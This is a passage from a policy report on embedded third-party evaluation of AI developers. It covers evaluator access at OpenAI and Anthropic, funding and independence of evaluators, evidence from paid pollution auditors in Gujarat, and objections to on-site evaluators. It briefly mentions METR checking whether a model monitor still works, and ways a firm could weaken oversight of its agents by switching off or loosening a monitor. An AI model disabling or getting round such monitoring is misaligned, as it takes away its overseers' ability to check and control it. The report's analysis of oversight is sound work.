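None of these arrangements is known to include surprise checks. Evaluators with a desk and a working login may not need them for systems they can already open, since they can look at those whenever they like. But Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any further access, and OpenAI learns from each request what Transluce is interested in.

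All of the evaluators can publish something, and METR has already reported on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. OpenAI's restrictions apply mostly to evidence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule keeps rumors out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true account, by not confirming it, if Apollo can't prove it another way. Apollo may still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

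Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will see results on internal-only models, but the public won't.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to make these agreements, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

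NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

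OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

The critics are right that the present terms let evaluators see far less than an employee can. An evaluator who may examine only the items listed in an agreement is unlikely to find a flaw like the one METR found at Anthropic, because nobody knew about that flaw beforehand and so nobody could have listed it. OpenAI plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which could still prove the critics wrong about its intentions.

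Even full access does not guarantee a useful result. Arthur Andersen had a large team inside Enron's building all year and still approved the accounts. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, asks how outsiders can make sure that the results are useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

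For now, the two companies' pledges are voluntary. On November 30, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei outlined a law that would require outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and risk assessments, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

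Illinois already has a narrower law, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Wirecard and Enron also hired their own auditors.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a second reason not to alarm its customers.

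Certain factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different way of paying these auditors. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had missed at least 88% of the violators.

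The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new system, which ran for two years and changed several things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mainly because the worst polluters improved. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference seems to come from better incentives rather than better auditors.

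Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It still provides much stronger evidence than the histories of Wirecard and Enron, where nobody can observe what an auditor paid by someone else would have done.

AI companies could copy some parts of this system more easily than others. They could pay into a shared fund now. Assigning evaluators at random is harder because few organizations are qualified and companies want to vet the people they admit. Re-testing requires a measurement that a second team can repeat, which is simple for smoke but much harder for a judgment about whether a model is deceptive. Another team could easily repeat METR's test of changing one setting to see whether the monitor still works.

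An unpaid evaluator is not fully independent either, because it has a reason to be gentle if it hopes to be invited back. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see how OpenAI used this power.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but thinks its assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

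### Objections to letting evaluators in

AI companies worry about their trade secrets, since evaluators in an office may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the company does not have to expose sensitive systems over the internet and can supply supervised laptops. They also suggest barring evaluators from joining a competitor for some time afterward. Employees may face no such restriction, so an evaluator could be less of a risk than an engineer who leaves.

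However, a company that supervises evaluators by logging everything they do will learn exactly what they check. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to work where the company can't watch or influence their tests, so that it can't prepare for the next ones. One compromise would be to let a separate security team read the logs and forbid it to share them with the people under examination.

Another objection is that inviting evaluators may create documents that an AI company's opponents can use in court. A court once ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that refuses evaluators has no such report to hand over. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to respond to court orders, but they accept that companies will have to bear much of this risk. A law requiring every developer to admit evaluators would at least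 end the disadvantage for those that volunteer.

The expense seems easier to justify, since several million dollars a year for a level 3 audit is little compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had slowed its model development and caused "great cost", so preventing one such incident might pay for many years of evaluation. Qualified people are scarcer than money, and staff whom METR places at Anthropic can't test other companies' models before release.

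The most serious objection is that evaluators may grow close to their hosts. American nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors each, and the regulator rotates them to limit this. But an evaluator who leaves takes away knowledge of the company's systems, which METR needed to find the labeling flaw. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator's off-site coworkers could review the findings instead. Carl Bass played a similar role at Andersen until Enron complained about him. Off-site reviewers therefore need protection from the host and the power to stop a report they disagree with.

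### Companies that only use AI agents

All of these arrangements are for companies that develop highly capable models, and the Illinois audit requirement applies only to large developers. Larkmoor only uses AI agents, so almost none of this applies to it.

Larkmoor's bank could still learn something if the firm rents model X from a developer that admits evaluators. The evaluators' reports might describe how model X behaves and how well the developer monitors its own agents. They would not show whether Larkmoor has switched off monitor Y, raised its threshold, or put agents on undeclared machines.

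Larkmoor could commission its own audit, but one level 2 audit is estimated to cost more than the firm would save in a year by replacing model X with a cheaper model (about $730,000, at $2,000 a day). A bank or insurer that wants to check a firm of this size needs a much cheaper method, and it has to secure the necessary access in its own contract with the firm.
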